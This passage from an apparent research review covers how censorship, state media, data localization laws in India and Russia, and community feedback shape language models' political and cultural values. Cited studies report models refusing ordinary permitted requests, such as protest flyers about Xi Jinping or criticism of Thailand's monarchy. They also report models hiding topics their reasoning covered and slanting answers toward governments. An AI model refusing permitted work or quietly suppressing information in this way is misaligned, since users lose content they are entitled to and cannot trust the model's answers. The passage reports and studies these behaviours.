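The same uncertainty makes it hard to say what a pluralistic model should do. If people in China really think better of their government than English-language writers do, a model designed for distributional pluralism should reflect that. But if censors have removed criticism from a corpus, we can't tell from it how common criticism would otherwise be. A model steered to answer "as a Chinese citizen" could give the government's view and sound authentic. Liu, Kaneko and Chu found that DeepSeek-R1 did not match Chinese survey answers especially closely, which is another reason not to treat a Chinese model as a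 stand-in for the Chinese public.

For the sixth study, the team chose 37 countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live, which makes the country's own media a likely source of text about its politics. Four models answered about 134 questions per country in English and in the national language. Where the press was less free, the answers in the national language tended to be more favourable to those in power. In the freest countries, there was little difference, or the answers in the national language were slightly more critical.

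This result is correlational, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Countries with less press freedom also differ in wealth and in how much their people write online. Two checks make some other explanations less likely. The pattern did not appear when the questions were about the United States or China, so models are not just more polite in certain languages. It also held when the team compared answers with those in Spanish or Chinese instead of English. The pattern is what one would expect if media control affects training data, but it can't prove this on its own.

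### The results on current models

Companies had retired most of the models in the Nature paper by the time it appeared, so the researchers repeated several of the studies online. *Model Audit* covers nine newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.3. All nine still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. *Cross-National Audit* again found more favourable answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom.

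The new figures exclude questions that a model refused in either language, whereas the paper included them. This matters most for Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which refused 23.8% and 22.5% of the questions in the Chinese-English comparison. In the audit of 37 countries, DeepSeek refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%. The results therefore describe only what models say when they answer, which leaves out part of DeepSeek's behaviour.

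A model can also have a small gap between languages because it favours China in both, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does. Its Chinese answer was judged more favourable than its English one in only 59% of comparisons about China, because the English answers were also strongly favourable and described the political system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* compares models within each language and ranks DeepSeek V4 Pro the most favourable to China in both, with about 40 times the odds of the average model.

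### Whether Chinese models learn censorship from the corpus or afterwards

Both Chinese and American developers can train on the censored Chinese web, so that text can't easily explain why DeepSeek is so much more favourable in English. Chinese developers may use more Chinese text, and the Llama experiment found some effect on English answers too. But a difference this large suggests that the developer's choices in selecting data or in post-training also matter.

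Refusals give stronger clues, because a model can only withhold something it has learned. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) asked DeepSeek-R1 to comment on 646 topics from an archive of articles that Chinese authorities had censored. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, so they could compare the two. For 12 topics (1.9%), the service returned an error or a blank. For another 72 (about 11%), the reasoning discussed the topic but the answer contained none of its keywords. Neither happened with 20 topics chosen as uncontroversial.

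In those 72 cases the model had evidently learned something about the subject from the corpus, and a later stage kept it out of the answer. Some of the 72 may not be evasions, because they were identified by counting keywords and an answer can discuss an event without naming it. The error messages appear to come from a filter on DeepSeek's servers, which would not affect someone who downloads the model. Other research has found censorship in the downloaded model too, so the server filter is not the only cause.

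*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with requests that differed only in whether they were set in China, a foreign country or an invented place. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government.

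That last result is hard to explain by training text alone. A model that had only absorbed the outlook of state media should help with a rally in the government's favour. Refusing fits what political scientists had already documented about Chinese censors, who try to prevent people from organising, whatever their cause. The models could tell criticism from organising, but they also refused some requests for harmless criticism, perhaps because a company risks more by answering too much than too little. Liu, Yu and colleagues do not claim to know whether the refusals came from the training data, post-training or software around the model. But they found the China gap in models whose weights anyone can download, so at least part of it is in the models themselves.

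Framing is harder to trace than refusal. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026), Yang, Liu and colleagues tested nine models that accept images, seven of them Chinese. They used 200 images on subjects such as Xinjiang, Tibet and the 2019 Hong Kong protests, and counted how often a response advanced the Chinese government's account. A response would count if, for example, it called detention camps in Xinjiang "vocational training centers" or described the 1989 photograph of a man facing tanks near Tiananmen Square as a military parade.

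Asking in Chinese roughly tripled the odds of such framing. A model that used it in 10% of its English answers would use it in about 25% of its Chinese ones. The increase was about the same for Chinese and non-Chinese models, which is consistent with it coming from Chinese text that developers everywhere use. Chinese models also used such framing more often than non-Chinese models in both languages, by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2 depending on which AI judge scored the answers. This difference was concentrated on politically sensitive subjects, which fits deliberate training to meet the rules, although a more heavily filtered corpus could also produce it.

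Over four generations, Alibaba's Qwen models refused fewer questions but more often framed their answers in the government's favour. The Chinese standard rewards this change because it lists questions that a model must not refuse. But the four models also differ in size and design, and nobody has shown that the standard caused the change. Users lose a warning as a result, since a refusal at least tells them that something is missing.

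Together, the audits suggest that refusals come mostly from post-training and server filters, while framing comes from both the corpus and the developer's later choices. Researchers could test this directly by asking a Chinese model the same questions before and after post-training, if the company publishes both versions. If the version from before post-training already described the camps in official terms, the corpus would be the main cause of that framing.

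### How the rules reach models built elsewhere

A government can affect a foreign model through its training data without any power over the developer. If censors delete a critical article, or an editor decides not to print it, crawlers never find it. When newspapers and websites copy government-scripted news, crawlers collect the copies, which look like the work of many independent writers. Waight and colleagues compare this to laundering because the chatbot's user sees the claim but not that a government wrote it.

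State media are also easier to collect than many newspapers. Governments pay for them and want people to read them, so they have less need for paywalls or the crawler bans now common among reputable news sites. Their influence is likely to be stronger in a language used mainly in one country, because developers can't turn to speakers elsewhere. It is also likely to be stronger in the smaller languages where Li and colleagues found that state outlets supply a substantial share of the web.

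Developers can also introduce Chinese influence by using Chinese models. The Apertus team used Qwen3-32B to score answers to controversial questions. If Qwen3-32B gives higher scores to the Chinese government's accounts of Xinjiang or Taiwan, training against those scores could have passed that bias on to Apertus. The team's published checks did not test for this.

Some American models seem to apply foreign speech laws to users who aren't subject to them. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a test by the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. The board's researchers, working from Australia, asked ten models, including a Chinese one, to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws and 14% of requests about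 five freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping and wrote all five about Donald Trump.

Propaganda in the training data probably didn't cause those refusals. When Gemini 3 Pro refused requests about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning cited laws against insulting the monarch. It seems to have extended a general caution about illegal acts to laws that didn't apply to the user. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests, which suggests developers can avoid the problem if they look for it.

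*State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a Good Authority article by the researchers who wrote the Nature paper, reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence models in the past. The researchers expect governments to try in future, and their results indicate that governments might succeed by publishing large amounts of free text, repeated in consistent wording, in a language with few other sources.

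Developers could reduce the influence of scripted news by searching for copied passages, as Waight and colleagues did, and giving the pages that contain them less weight in training. This requires a collection of known scripts, which exists for China but probably not for most of the 37 countries in the audit. It also would not restore what censors removed. Archives outside China preserve some of that material, including the archive from which Qiu and colleagues took their 646 topics. Training on these archives would restore views that their writers had meant to publish. It could also expose writers who have since deleted their posts or stopped using their real names, and many of them can't safely tell a foreign company whether they consent to this.

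## Data localization and national models in India and Russia

Data localization laws in India and Russia govern where companies keep records about people, whereas China's rules directly restrict what a model may learn. The localization laws therefore have little effect on the published text that makes up most training corpora, but they could affect which developers can train models on people's private chats. The Indian and Russian governments also want models built domestically, and in July 2026 Russia's parliament passed a law requiring such models to comply with the country's "traditional moral and spiritual values".

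### What each law restricts

A 2018 draft of India's data protection law would have made companies keep a copy of all personal data in India, and keep an undefined class of "critical" data only there, according to Malviya and Singh (2025) in *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Mandate under the Data Protection Regime*. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 instead allows transfers to any country except those the government specifically restricts. Stricter laws for particular sectors stay in force under section 16 of the Act, as reproduced in ICAI's *Processing of personal data outside India*. One example is the central bank's 2018 order to store payment data in India.

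The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) also let the government set conditions on making personal data available to foreign states or bodies they control. The government can also list kinds of data that large companies it designates may not send abroad. Malviya and Singh object that a company can't predict whether the government will designate it or which data the list will cover.

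The provisions on consent, public data and transfers do not apply yet. They take effect in May 2027, 18 months after 13 November 2025, according to the official text, India Code's *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023). Dhumal, in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet*, questions why companies are already redrafting contracts as if the transfer rules applied.

Russia's law is stricter than India's and already in force. *Data Localization* (Medine, 2024) describes the 2014 version as a mirroring rule, under which companies could store Russians' data abroad if they kept a duplicate in Russia. Russia tightened the rule in July 2025, and companies must now collect citizens' data into databases inside the country. Transferring the data abroad afterwards is regulated separately. *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta,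 2026) rates each country's law from 0 to 6 by how hard it makes such transfers. Russia scores 5 because transfers need a regulator's approval unless the destination's protections count as adequate. India scores 1, though that rating predates its 2025 rules.

| Kind of data | India, from May 2027 | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Account records and private chats | Developer needs consent or another legal basis; transfers allowed unless the government restricts them | Company must collect them into a database in Russia; some transfers need approval |
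| Health and payment records | The same, plus any stricter law for the sector | The same |
| A person's own public posts | Apparently outside the Act | Platform must store users' data in Russia, but crawlers can still copy public pages |
| Articles and books | Covered only where they contain personal data | Mostly unaffected, including copies already in foreign corpora |

Chats are probably the most important of these for a model's values, because they show what people ask and which answers they reject. A foreign company can currently transfer its Indian users' chats to its own country and use them in post-training. To do the same with Russian users' chats, it would first need a local database and possibly permission. A Russian company could add those chats to its feedback pool without moving them out of the country.

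Indian users will be able to withdraw consent, but under the Act, withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful. A developer that had already trained a model on someone's chats could therefore presumably keep it.

### Public posts and what others write about people

The Indian Act excludes personal data that people have made public themselves, or that someone else had a legal duty to publish. Its example is a woman who reveals personal data while blogging her views. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Five ways in which the DPDPA could shape the development of AI* notes that the exclusion goes further than similar provisions elsewhere and could make it easier to train models on scraped data. Meta had to give Europeans a form for objecting to the use of their public posts, but Indians would apparently have no such right under the Act. Meta hopes that the Act and Indian copyright provisions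 will attract AI data centres, according to *Meta Hopes India's DPDP Act and Copyright Provisions Can Attract AI Data*.

According to IAPP's *Scraping public data in India*, ministers told parliament that organisations scraping public data must still meet the Act's consent duties, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's wording. The 2025 rules did not settle the question. Law School Policy Review (2026) points out that they leave "made publicly available" undefined, and finds nothing in them to suggest that the research exemption normally covers large-scale AI training.

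The exclusion covers what people publish about themselves, but not what others choose to publish about them. If a Dalit student (a member of the castes that others once treated as untouchable) posts about discrimination at college, a developer may use the post, but would need consent or another legal basis to use a classmate's post about that student. An objection through Meta's European form has the opposite effect, removing the user's own posts and leaving what others write. In principle, the Indian rule could narrow the representational gap by favouring people's own accounts of their lives.

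India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act exempts personal data that people have voluntarily made public themselves. The Internet and Mobile Association of India, an industry group, complained that AI companies can't practically check whether all public data was shared this way, and asked the government to relax the rule, according to Business Today's *IAMAI seeks exemption for AI firms from certain data privacy rules* (2025). A company would have to identify who wrote each sentence and whom it describes. The Act also protects only identifiable individuals. A post that insults an entire caste without naming anyone contains no personal data, so the Act wouldn't require companies to remove it from their training data.

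### Whether localization helps developers at home

Supporters of localization hope it will bring business to domestic data centres, which local AI developers might also use. To test whether the data centres appear, Kässi and Lehdonvirta tracked openings and closures in 158 countries from 2010 to 2024. They compared countries that adopted transfer rules at least as strict as the EU's with countries that had not.

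Across all countries, stricter rules were followed by an estimated 0.68 more data centres a year, but this estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. In countries where more of the economy serves consumers directly, the estimate was 1.3 more a year, a third above the earlier average and statistically significant. In the half of countries with the smallest economies, it was 0.005. Cryptocurrency-mining sites, which these laws don't affect, showed no response, so a general building boom is a less likely explanation.

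The study divides countries by total GDP rather than income per person. India is therefore in the upper half despite its low average income, and it might gain data centres if its government used the new powers to restrict transfers. However, the study counts data centres rather than models, and a data centre that stores shopping records doesn't necessarily help anyone train a language model.

Medine calls localization a "tax" on the poor because companies that can't use cheap international cloud services pass their higher costs on to the customers who can least afford them. Medine is mainly concerned with services such as banking, but the same costs could fall on a community in a small country that wanted to run its own speech model. Malviya and Singh argue that strict localization splits up datasets and so makes AI models biased or less accurate. They cite no experiment, and they accept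 localization for sensitive data. Splitting up the data could also leave a local developer better off if only foreign companies would otherwise train on it.

India's larger problem may be that it has too little text and money. The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* (2025) estimates that Indian companies received 3% of venture capital for training data up to 2023, compared with 56% for American ones. About 7.6% of the world's people speak Hindi, and a similar share of YouTube videos are in Hindi. But Hindi is not among the seven leading languages for web pages in the World Bank's breakdown, whereas Russian accounts for 6% of pages. Russian developers therefore start with plenty of written text, while Indian developers may have to transcribe speech from a video platform that an American company controls, and keeping Indian users' records in India would not change that.

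### What makes a model national

The World Bank warns that poorer countries often can't afford to build local models, and suggests adapting open ones. The Russian law allows this in one of its two categories of domestic model. The law covers models with at least one billion parameters, according to *俄国家杜马通过人工智能监管法案* (2026) ("Russia's State Duma passes AI regulation bill"), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A "sovereign" model must come from a Russian company that fully controls it at every stage, can reproduce it, and runs it in Russian data centres. A "national" model must also come from a Russian company but may contain foreign components with open-source licences.

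The text available so far doesn't settle how much of a national model can be foreign.

The government still has to write the detailed regulations, according to the State Duma's *Принят закон о развитии технологий искусственного интеллекта в России* (2026) ("Law on the development of AI technologies in Russia passed"). If they allow a Russian company to start from an open Chinese or American model, foreign developers will have chosen nearly all of the pretraining text, and the company will have to add Russian values in post-training.

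Developers of sovereign and national models get access to state data for training, according to Xinhua's *Russia passes AI law establishing legal framework for foundation models* (2026). Neither Xinhua nor the Duma mentions a way for the people in those records to refuse. The government may also require its own information systems and other sensitive sectors to use only these models. Sputnik Arabic's *بوتين يوقع قانونا يؤسس لتطوير نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي السيادية في روسيا* (2026) ("Putin signs a law establishing the development of sovereign AI models in Russia") reported on 26 July that President Vladimir Putin had signed the law. The requirements for sovereign and national models start in March 2027, but existing systems are exempt until September 2032 if their data stays in Russia.

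Both kinds of model need official confirmation that they comply with Russian law and traditional values. A 2022 presidential decree lists these values, which include patriotism, strong families and collectivism, but also mercy and human rights. *Госдума России приняла закон «О поддержке развития технологий искусственного интеллекта»* (2026) ("Russia's State Duma passes the law 'On supporting the development of AI technologies'"), a post on a Russian Linux site, calls this requirement perhaps the law's most unusual provision, because officials would be checking the model's weights, which are numbers, for spiritual and moral values. In practice they would presumably check the model's answers, as Chinese assessors do.

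Russia has large domestic models, including GigaChat from the state-controlled bank Sber and models from the search company Yandex. India's government has relied more on funding, and in April 2025 it chose the startup Sarvam AI to build a model for Indian languages. India's data protection Act sets no requirements for a model's values.

### American and Chinese models on debate statements

A model might reflect its home country's values because of who built it, even without any official test. Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements*, looked for this in two American and two Chinese models.

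The researchers collected statements from Kialo, a debate website, such as "Unpaid internships should be banned". The four models judged which statements were relevant to the social psychologist Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, and scored what agreeing with each one would imply on a scale from −2 to 2. Four people checked a sample of the relevance judgments and confirmed about 95% of them. The researchers then asked the same four models whether they agreed with each of the remaining 281 statements, five times in English and five in Chinese, and kept the most frequent answer.

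On statements that divided the American and Chinese models, each pair's answers leaned the same way as those of people in its own country on all six dimensions. For example, the American models generally supported banning unpaid internships, while the Chinese models tended to disagree. The researchers interpret the Chinese models' answers as greater acceptance of hierarchy. They conclude that models reflect the values of the countries that developed them.

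That comparison leaves out every statement on which the two pairs agreed. The average scores for all relevant statements, with each model answering in its home language, show a much less clear pattern.

| Dimension | GPT-4.1 (US) | Llama 3 (US) | DeepSeek-R1 (China) | Qwen 2.5 (China) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of unequal power | −0.10 | −0.52 | −0.43 | −0.04 |
| Individualism | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
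| Achievement and fixed gender roles | −0.33 | −0.58 | −0.55 | 0.00 |
| Avoidance of uncertainty | −0.67 | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.48 |
| Long-term orientation | 0.18 | 1.09 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Indulgence | −0.34 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.70 |

On all six dimensions, the two American models differ from each other more than the American average differs from the Chinese average. DeepSeek is closer to Llama than to Qwen on five of them. A model's developer would therefore predict these scores better than its country of origin.

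Negru and colleagues acknowledge that DeepSeek is an outlier. They suggest that it and Qwen may capture different but equally valid sides of Chinese culture, or that DeepSeek's developers had international users in mind. The first explanation makes the theory hard to disprove, because almost any answer could then count as Chinese. The method has other weaknesses. The models being tested also scored the statements, the human checkers came from the United States and Europe, and no Chinese speaker checked the machine-translated prompts.

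Changing the language made no statistically significant difference to most scores. But Waight and colleagues found large differences between Chinese and English answers about China's government. Both results can be true if state media changes what a model says about those in power more than what it says about internships or working hours.

Negru and colleagues think a model's values more plausibly come from post-training than pretraining, though they did not test this. If they are right, a government that wants a model to reflect its country's values would achieve more by choosing who writes and rates the example answers than by controlling where data is stored.

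The study includes no Indian or Russian model, and its results give little reason to assume that one would reflect Indian or Russian values. To test this directly, researchers could ask a domestic model and several foreign ones the same everyday questions in the same language, then compare their answers with those of different groups within the country.

### Whose values count as national

A model can match a national average and still misrepresent most of the country. If a country had two equally populous regions, and 80% of people approved of marriage between castes in one and 20% in the other, a model that gave approving answers half the time would match the national average but be off by 30 points in each region.

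*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) used data from over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to show that leaving out some groups within a country changed the estimate of its values. Telling a model which culture to represent brought its answers closer to people's, but they were still less varied and disproportionately reflected particular subgroups. A national model could also overrepresent some groups if its developers recruited raters mainly from educated people in Moscow or Delhi.

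Yao and colleagues also found that people's answers to abstract questionnaires only weakly predicted which values they prioritized in concrete situations. This complicates Russia's planned confirmation, because officials could agree on a value and still disagree about how to apply it, as with the articles of the Swiss charter. Whoever writes the test questions and marks the answers would therefore decide which interpretation of the official list applies.

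A single list also has to cover all of Russia, including republics such as Tatarstan, Chechnya and Sakha, which have their own languages and religious traditions. If the government requires certified models in official systems, people in these republics could have to use a model that officials approved against the national list, regardless of how it answers in Tatar or Chechen.

India's Act requires companies to let people read consent notices in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the constitution. The list does not include Bhili, which has about ten million speakers. The Act gives rights only to individuals, so a Bhil village that wanted to keep its songs out of a model could not refuse as a community, whether the developer was in California or Bengaluru.

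## Feedback gathered from chosen communities

A village that cannot legally keep its songs out of a model's training data might still influence how the model behaves. In post-training, developers need people to write example answers, rate responses or share their chats, and choose whom to ask. If this stage largely decides the values a model expresses, a community could withhold its recordings and stories and still teach the model to answer in ways its members find acceptable.

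### Which stage of training sets a model's values

Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, followed four small Llama 3 and Qwen3 models through post-training. The models learned first from example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then from pairs of answers in which a judge had preferred one to the other (preference optimization). At intervals, the researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify the answers as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92%.

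The example answers changed the models' positions quickly. After training on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the smaller Llama model was 38 percentage points more likely to be neutral on immigration. This shift was close to its peak within the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of AI-written instructions and answers, became 15 points more likely to support immigration. These shifts matched the datasets, where about 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, and any change in the models' positions on immigration was a side effect.

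Preference optimization on two popular datasets changed the model's positions much less. In most of the pairs, both answers took a similar position and differed in length or tone, so the model had little to learn about values. Bhatia and colleagues call the changes minimal, which is a bit too strong, because one of the three methods they tried raised support on climate change by 27 points, more than Alpaca had raised support for immigration. When they wrote new pairs that set a supportive answer against an opposed one, a common method called DPO raised support for immigration by 53 points, while another, PPO, had almost no effect. They also cite a 2026 report that example answers drive the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini, so the pattern may not be limited to small models.

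But they did not test pretraining. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) reports that most models already lean politically before post-training. The researchers used AI classifiers to label samples of the training data for three open model families, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They also asked the models about 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, repeating each many times in different wordings.

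About 5.4% of the pretraining documents had a political slant, compared with 2.5% of the post-training ones. But the political text in post-training was more one-sided, with 4.5 to 6.3 left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one, compared with 1.7 to 2.6 in pretraining. Across eight policy issues, the models' positions correlated with those in their training data at 0.88 on average, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. For OLMo 3, the correlation was already 0.92 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after the model learned from example answers.

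Those correlations can't show which text the models' positions came from. The positions in the four pretraining corpora are so similar (0.96 on average) that a model would probably match a corpus it wasn't trained on almost as well as its own. The pretraining and post-training data also lean the same way, so Ceron and colleagues can't separate the effects of the two stages.

There is better evidence for pretraining's influence in an experiment where copies of Llama 2 were trained on different Chinese news, received identical post-training and still answered differently about China's government. This is compatible with *Value Drifts*, since example answers can quickly change a model's position on the subjects they cover, while the corpus may matter more for other subjects. Standard post-training data often covers immigration but probably rarely covers how a Hausa family should settle an inheritance,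 so a model would have to answer that question from its pretraining corpus.

### Majorities grow during training

A group's share of the feedback also matters, and models can exaggerate the imbalance. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups disagreed, such as Democrats and Republicans. They trained three models on answers from both groups, mixed in 11 proportions from 0% to 100%. They then scored each model's agreement with the first group as

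$$A = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave each group's majority answer. If the first group supplied 70% of the training examples and the model scored 0.9, it would have amplified that group's majority by 20 points.

All three models amplified the majority on questions covered in training. Their answers to other questions also shifted towards the larger group, but less. Letting the models reason before answering mostly removed the amplification and kept their answers close to the training proportions.

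A community that supplies 10% of a feedback pool, even if that is its fair share, may therefore see its views in much less than 10% of the model's answers. How easily a developer can correct this later depends on the training method. A second round of training on example answers brought a Llama model back to an even balance when each side supplied between 40% and 60% of the examples, whichever side the model had favoured. With DPO, an evenly balanced mix left the model near where it had started, and strongly slanted versions needed a clear majority of examples from the other side to reach balance. Liu, Xu and colleagues also found that smaller models picked up a slant from training on a larger model's output, even when that output contained no opinion questions. A developer that trains on another company's model output can therefore take on the slant of that company's feedback pool without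 knowing who was in it.

### Four ways of asking people

Researchers and governments have involved particular groups in very different ways. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) recorded how people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers. The Government of Iceland's *Head start for Icelandic* (2023) announced that Icelanders had helped to train GPT-4. Yao and colleagues released their Re³Culture dataset in October 2026. In *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026) worked with teachers in Hawaiʻi on tools for checking AI models' output about Hawaiian culture.

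| Project | Who took part | What they provided | Who controls the data | What changed in a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers | Ratings linked to a profile under a pseudonym | Published; anyone may reuse participants' text with credit, but model answers only non-commercially | Nothing directly; developers can train on it |
| Iceland | 40 volunteers | Choices between GPT-4's answers | OpenAI, for what it trained on | GPT-4 received further training; its effect on values is unknown |
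| Re³Culture | Over 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore | Questionnaires, ranked values and written answers | The research team | Nothing; the project produced a dataset |
| Hawaiʻi | 22 public school educators | Designs for auditing tools | The community, under the proposed design | Nothing |

PRISM is now dated because its participants were reacting to models from early 2024 or before, but researchers still use it. The 550 questions in *Value Drifts* came from its conversations. PRISM included samples matched to the British and American censuses, so researchers can compare groups within those two countries. Everyone took part in English, which leaves out most speakers of the languages that data sovereignty rules concern.

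The government of Iceland, which has fewer than 400,000 people, wanted OpenAI to have better Icelandic data. Miðeind, an Icelandic language technology company, assembled volunteers who chose between four GPT-4 answers to each request. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4 still made grammatical errors, wrote Icelandic that sounded translated and got cultural facts wrong. As an example of progress, it reported that GPT-4 gave Donald Duck's Icelandic name, Andrés Önd, while an earlier ChatGPT model gave his English name. This compares two generations of model, so it doesn't measure the effect of the volunteers' feedback.

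Forty people may be enough to correct grammar and the names of cartoon characters, since most Icelanders would agree on the answers. They would be far too few to represent Icelanders' views on immigration or religion, and the project did not set out to do that. OpenAI has also replaced GPT-4 several times, and it decides whether the volunteers' work carries over to newer models. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, still proposes a playbook based on the collaboration for other languages and cultures with few resources.

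State policy in Hawaiʻi requires public schools to teach Hawaiian language and culture. The teachers there began their feedback with AI errors they had seen in class. Half of the 22 participants had personally come across bias when using AI for teaching, and one had found ChatGPT mixing up two traditional stories about the demigod Maui. The researchers also showed them an AI-written maths puzzle about picking pineapples, a crop that many of them associated with colonisation, and an account of Captain Cook that left out his attempt to kidnap a ruling chief.

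In four one-hour workshops, the teachers designed tools to trace sources, show which perspectives an answer includes or leaves out, and flag harmful passages. The source tool differs most from ordinary fact-checking. Hawaiian stories and proverbs have several legitimate interpretations, so participants wanted to see who wrote a source and who taught the writer, because a link to a web page would not tell them whether to trust the source.

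Zhao and colleagues turned these ideas into a design for a browser extension, with a database of reports that the community would host itself. They have not tested whether it works. The teachers disagreed about who should run it. One group preferred state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third suggested that each school decide. The teachers also differed in which problems they noticed. Some saw nothing wrong with the pineapple puzzle, and some had never heard of the carved bamboo stamp in one of the test images. A tool that gave every teacher's report equal weight could miss errors that only people with deep knowledge of Hawaiian culture would recognise.

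### What Re³Culture found about measuring a culture's values

The Re³Culture team first considered the crowdworking site Prolific, but the site had only dozens of people available in China and Singapore. The team instead paid local companies to recruit at least 150 people in each of the four countries. Applicants had to show a lasting connection to the culture, through things like nationality, language, family background and years of residence. The team balanced participants by age, gender and, depending on the country, region or ethnicity.

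Participants filled in two standard values questionnaires, then chose realistic questions on subjects such as family or work. For each question, they ranked the values that mattered, wrote an answer and said what answers they would consider inappropriate. They responded both for themselves and as they thought their community would expect. The team collected answers to more than 6,000 questions.

The researchers tested how well one group could stand in for another by treating each country's full sample as the target and measuring how far other groups were from it. People from another of the four countries were a worse substitute than a random subset of the target sample, even when the subset had fewer people. On one questionnaire, groups within a culture differed from each other by 0.306 on average, close to the 0.354 between cultures. A developer who asked only young people in Seoul could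 therefore be nearly as wrong about South Korea as one who asked people in Japan.

Models answering as members of a culture did worse than random human samples, and their answers were less varied even when the researchers specified a person's age or region. Their answers were closer to those of adults under 45 than to those of older people. In Singapore, they matched Chinese, Malay and Indian participants better than smaller groups such as Eurasians. They were usually closer to what participants thought their community expected than to what participants valued themselves. A model trained on such answers could learn publicly accepted values that many members of the culture privately don't share.

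Choices between answers were weak evidence of values. Yao and colleagues looked at the reasons PRISM participants gave for their preferences in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% mentioned agreement with their values, compared with 55.7% who mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% who mentioned factual accuracy. The share mentioning values did not rise steadily as the two answers differed more in the values they expressed. It was 5.7% for the most similar quarter of pairs, peaked at 15.5% in the next quarter and fell to 10.4% for the most different quarter.

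An AI classifier assigned these reasons, and people may not mention a value that influenced their choice. Still, the result helps explain why preference data had so little effect in *Value Drifts*. A rater may choose a well-written answer over a clumsy one that fits their values better, and the developer will record that choice as a preference.

Even people's own answers can leave out their reasons. A participant in Singapore and one in China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for spreading misinformation, but the Singaporean participant cared mainly about accuracy and the Chinese participant about public safety and social order. A model that learned only their shared conclusion might treat a true report that caused unrest very differently from how one of them would.

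Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. In questions about law and rights, they gave conformity more weight than self-direction, but in questions about personal life choices they gave self-direction three times as much weight.

The dataset also has gaps. The team kept only questions that AI models answered substantially differently when playing people from different cultures, and participants then chose from this pool. This filtering may have favoured cultural differences that the models had already learned and excluded ones they had not. Participants also had to be at least somewhat familiar with language models. In China, the team balanced the sample across five broad regions, which would not guarantee that Tibetans or Uyghurs were included.

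### Whose chats become feedback

Projects like these collect little feedback compared with what companies can get from everyday use. Whose feedback is included in that larger set depends largely on national rules and companies' default settings.

Most consumer AI products in China train on chats by default, and Meta does the same in Europe. Proton's Lumo assistant gets feedback from users only if they volunteer it. Russia's localization rules make it easier for domestic developers than for foreign developers to access chats, and India's consent rules will not apply until May 2027.

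Consent defaults can affect whose chats a company collects more than almost anything about the users themselves. Suppose a chatbot has a million users in each of two countries. In the first, the company uses everyone's chats unless they object, and 10% do. In the second, it asks permission, and 5% agree. The pool contains 900,000 people from the first country and 50,000 from the second, a ratio of 18 to 1. If the company doesn't correct for this, the amplification that Liu, Xu and colleagues measured could make the imbalance in the model's answers even larger.

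If a country's rules keep chats inside its borders, a foreign company can still collect feedback in that country's language from speakers elsewhere. Russian speakers in Germany or Kazakhstan, for example, may see politics, family and religion differently from people in Russia. A foreign model could learn to talk to Russians mainly from Russian speakers abroad.

Chats may teach a model little about users' values. Training on WildChat made models more neutral, probably because its answers came from GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides. A company that trains a new model to imitate the answers in old chats may therefore teach it the old model's positions. Users' messages mostly show what they want to discuss. If they click to approve an answer, they may just mean that it was useful, as most PRISM participants did.

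People whose chats are missing from the pool are still at a disadvantage. A developer who never sees what Bhili speakers ask won't know which questions the model should answer well, and is unlikely to commission example answers on those subjects.

### Whether feedback can replace withheld text

In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training can't align a model with a culture that is missing from its data. They used a language model to label whether each of 5.6 million items from popular datasets had cultural content, such as a festival, a local custom or a translation request.

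| Dataset | Stage of training | Items with cultural content |
|---|---|---|
| CulturaX | Pretraining | 65.0% |
| Dolci Instruct | Example answers | 12.1% |
| UltraFeedback | Preferences, judged by AI | 17.9% |
| OpenThoughts | Reasoning | 0.8% |
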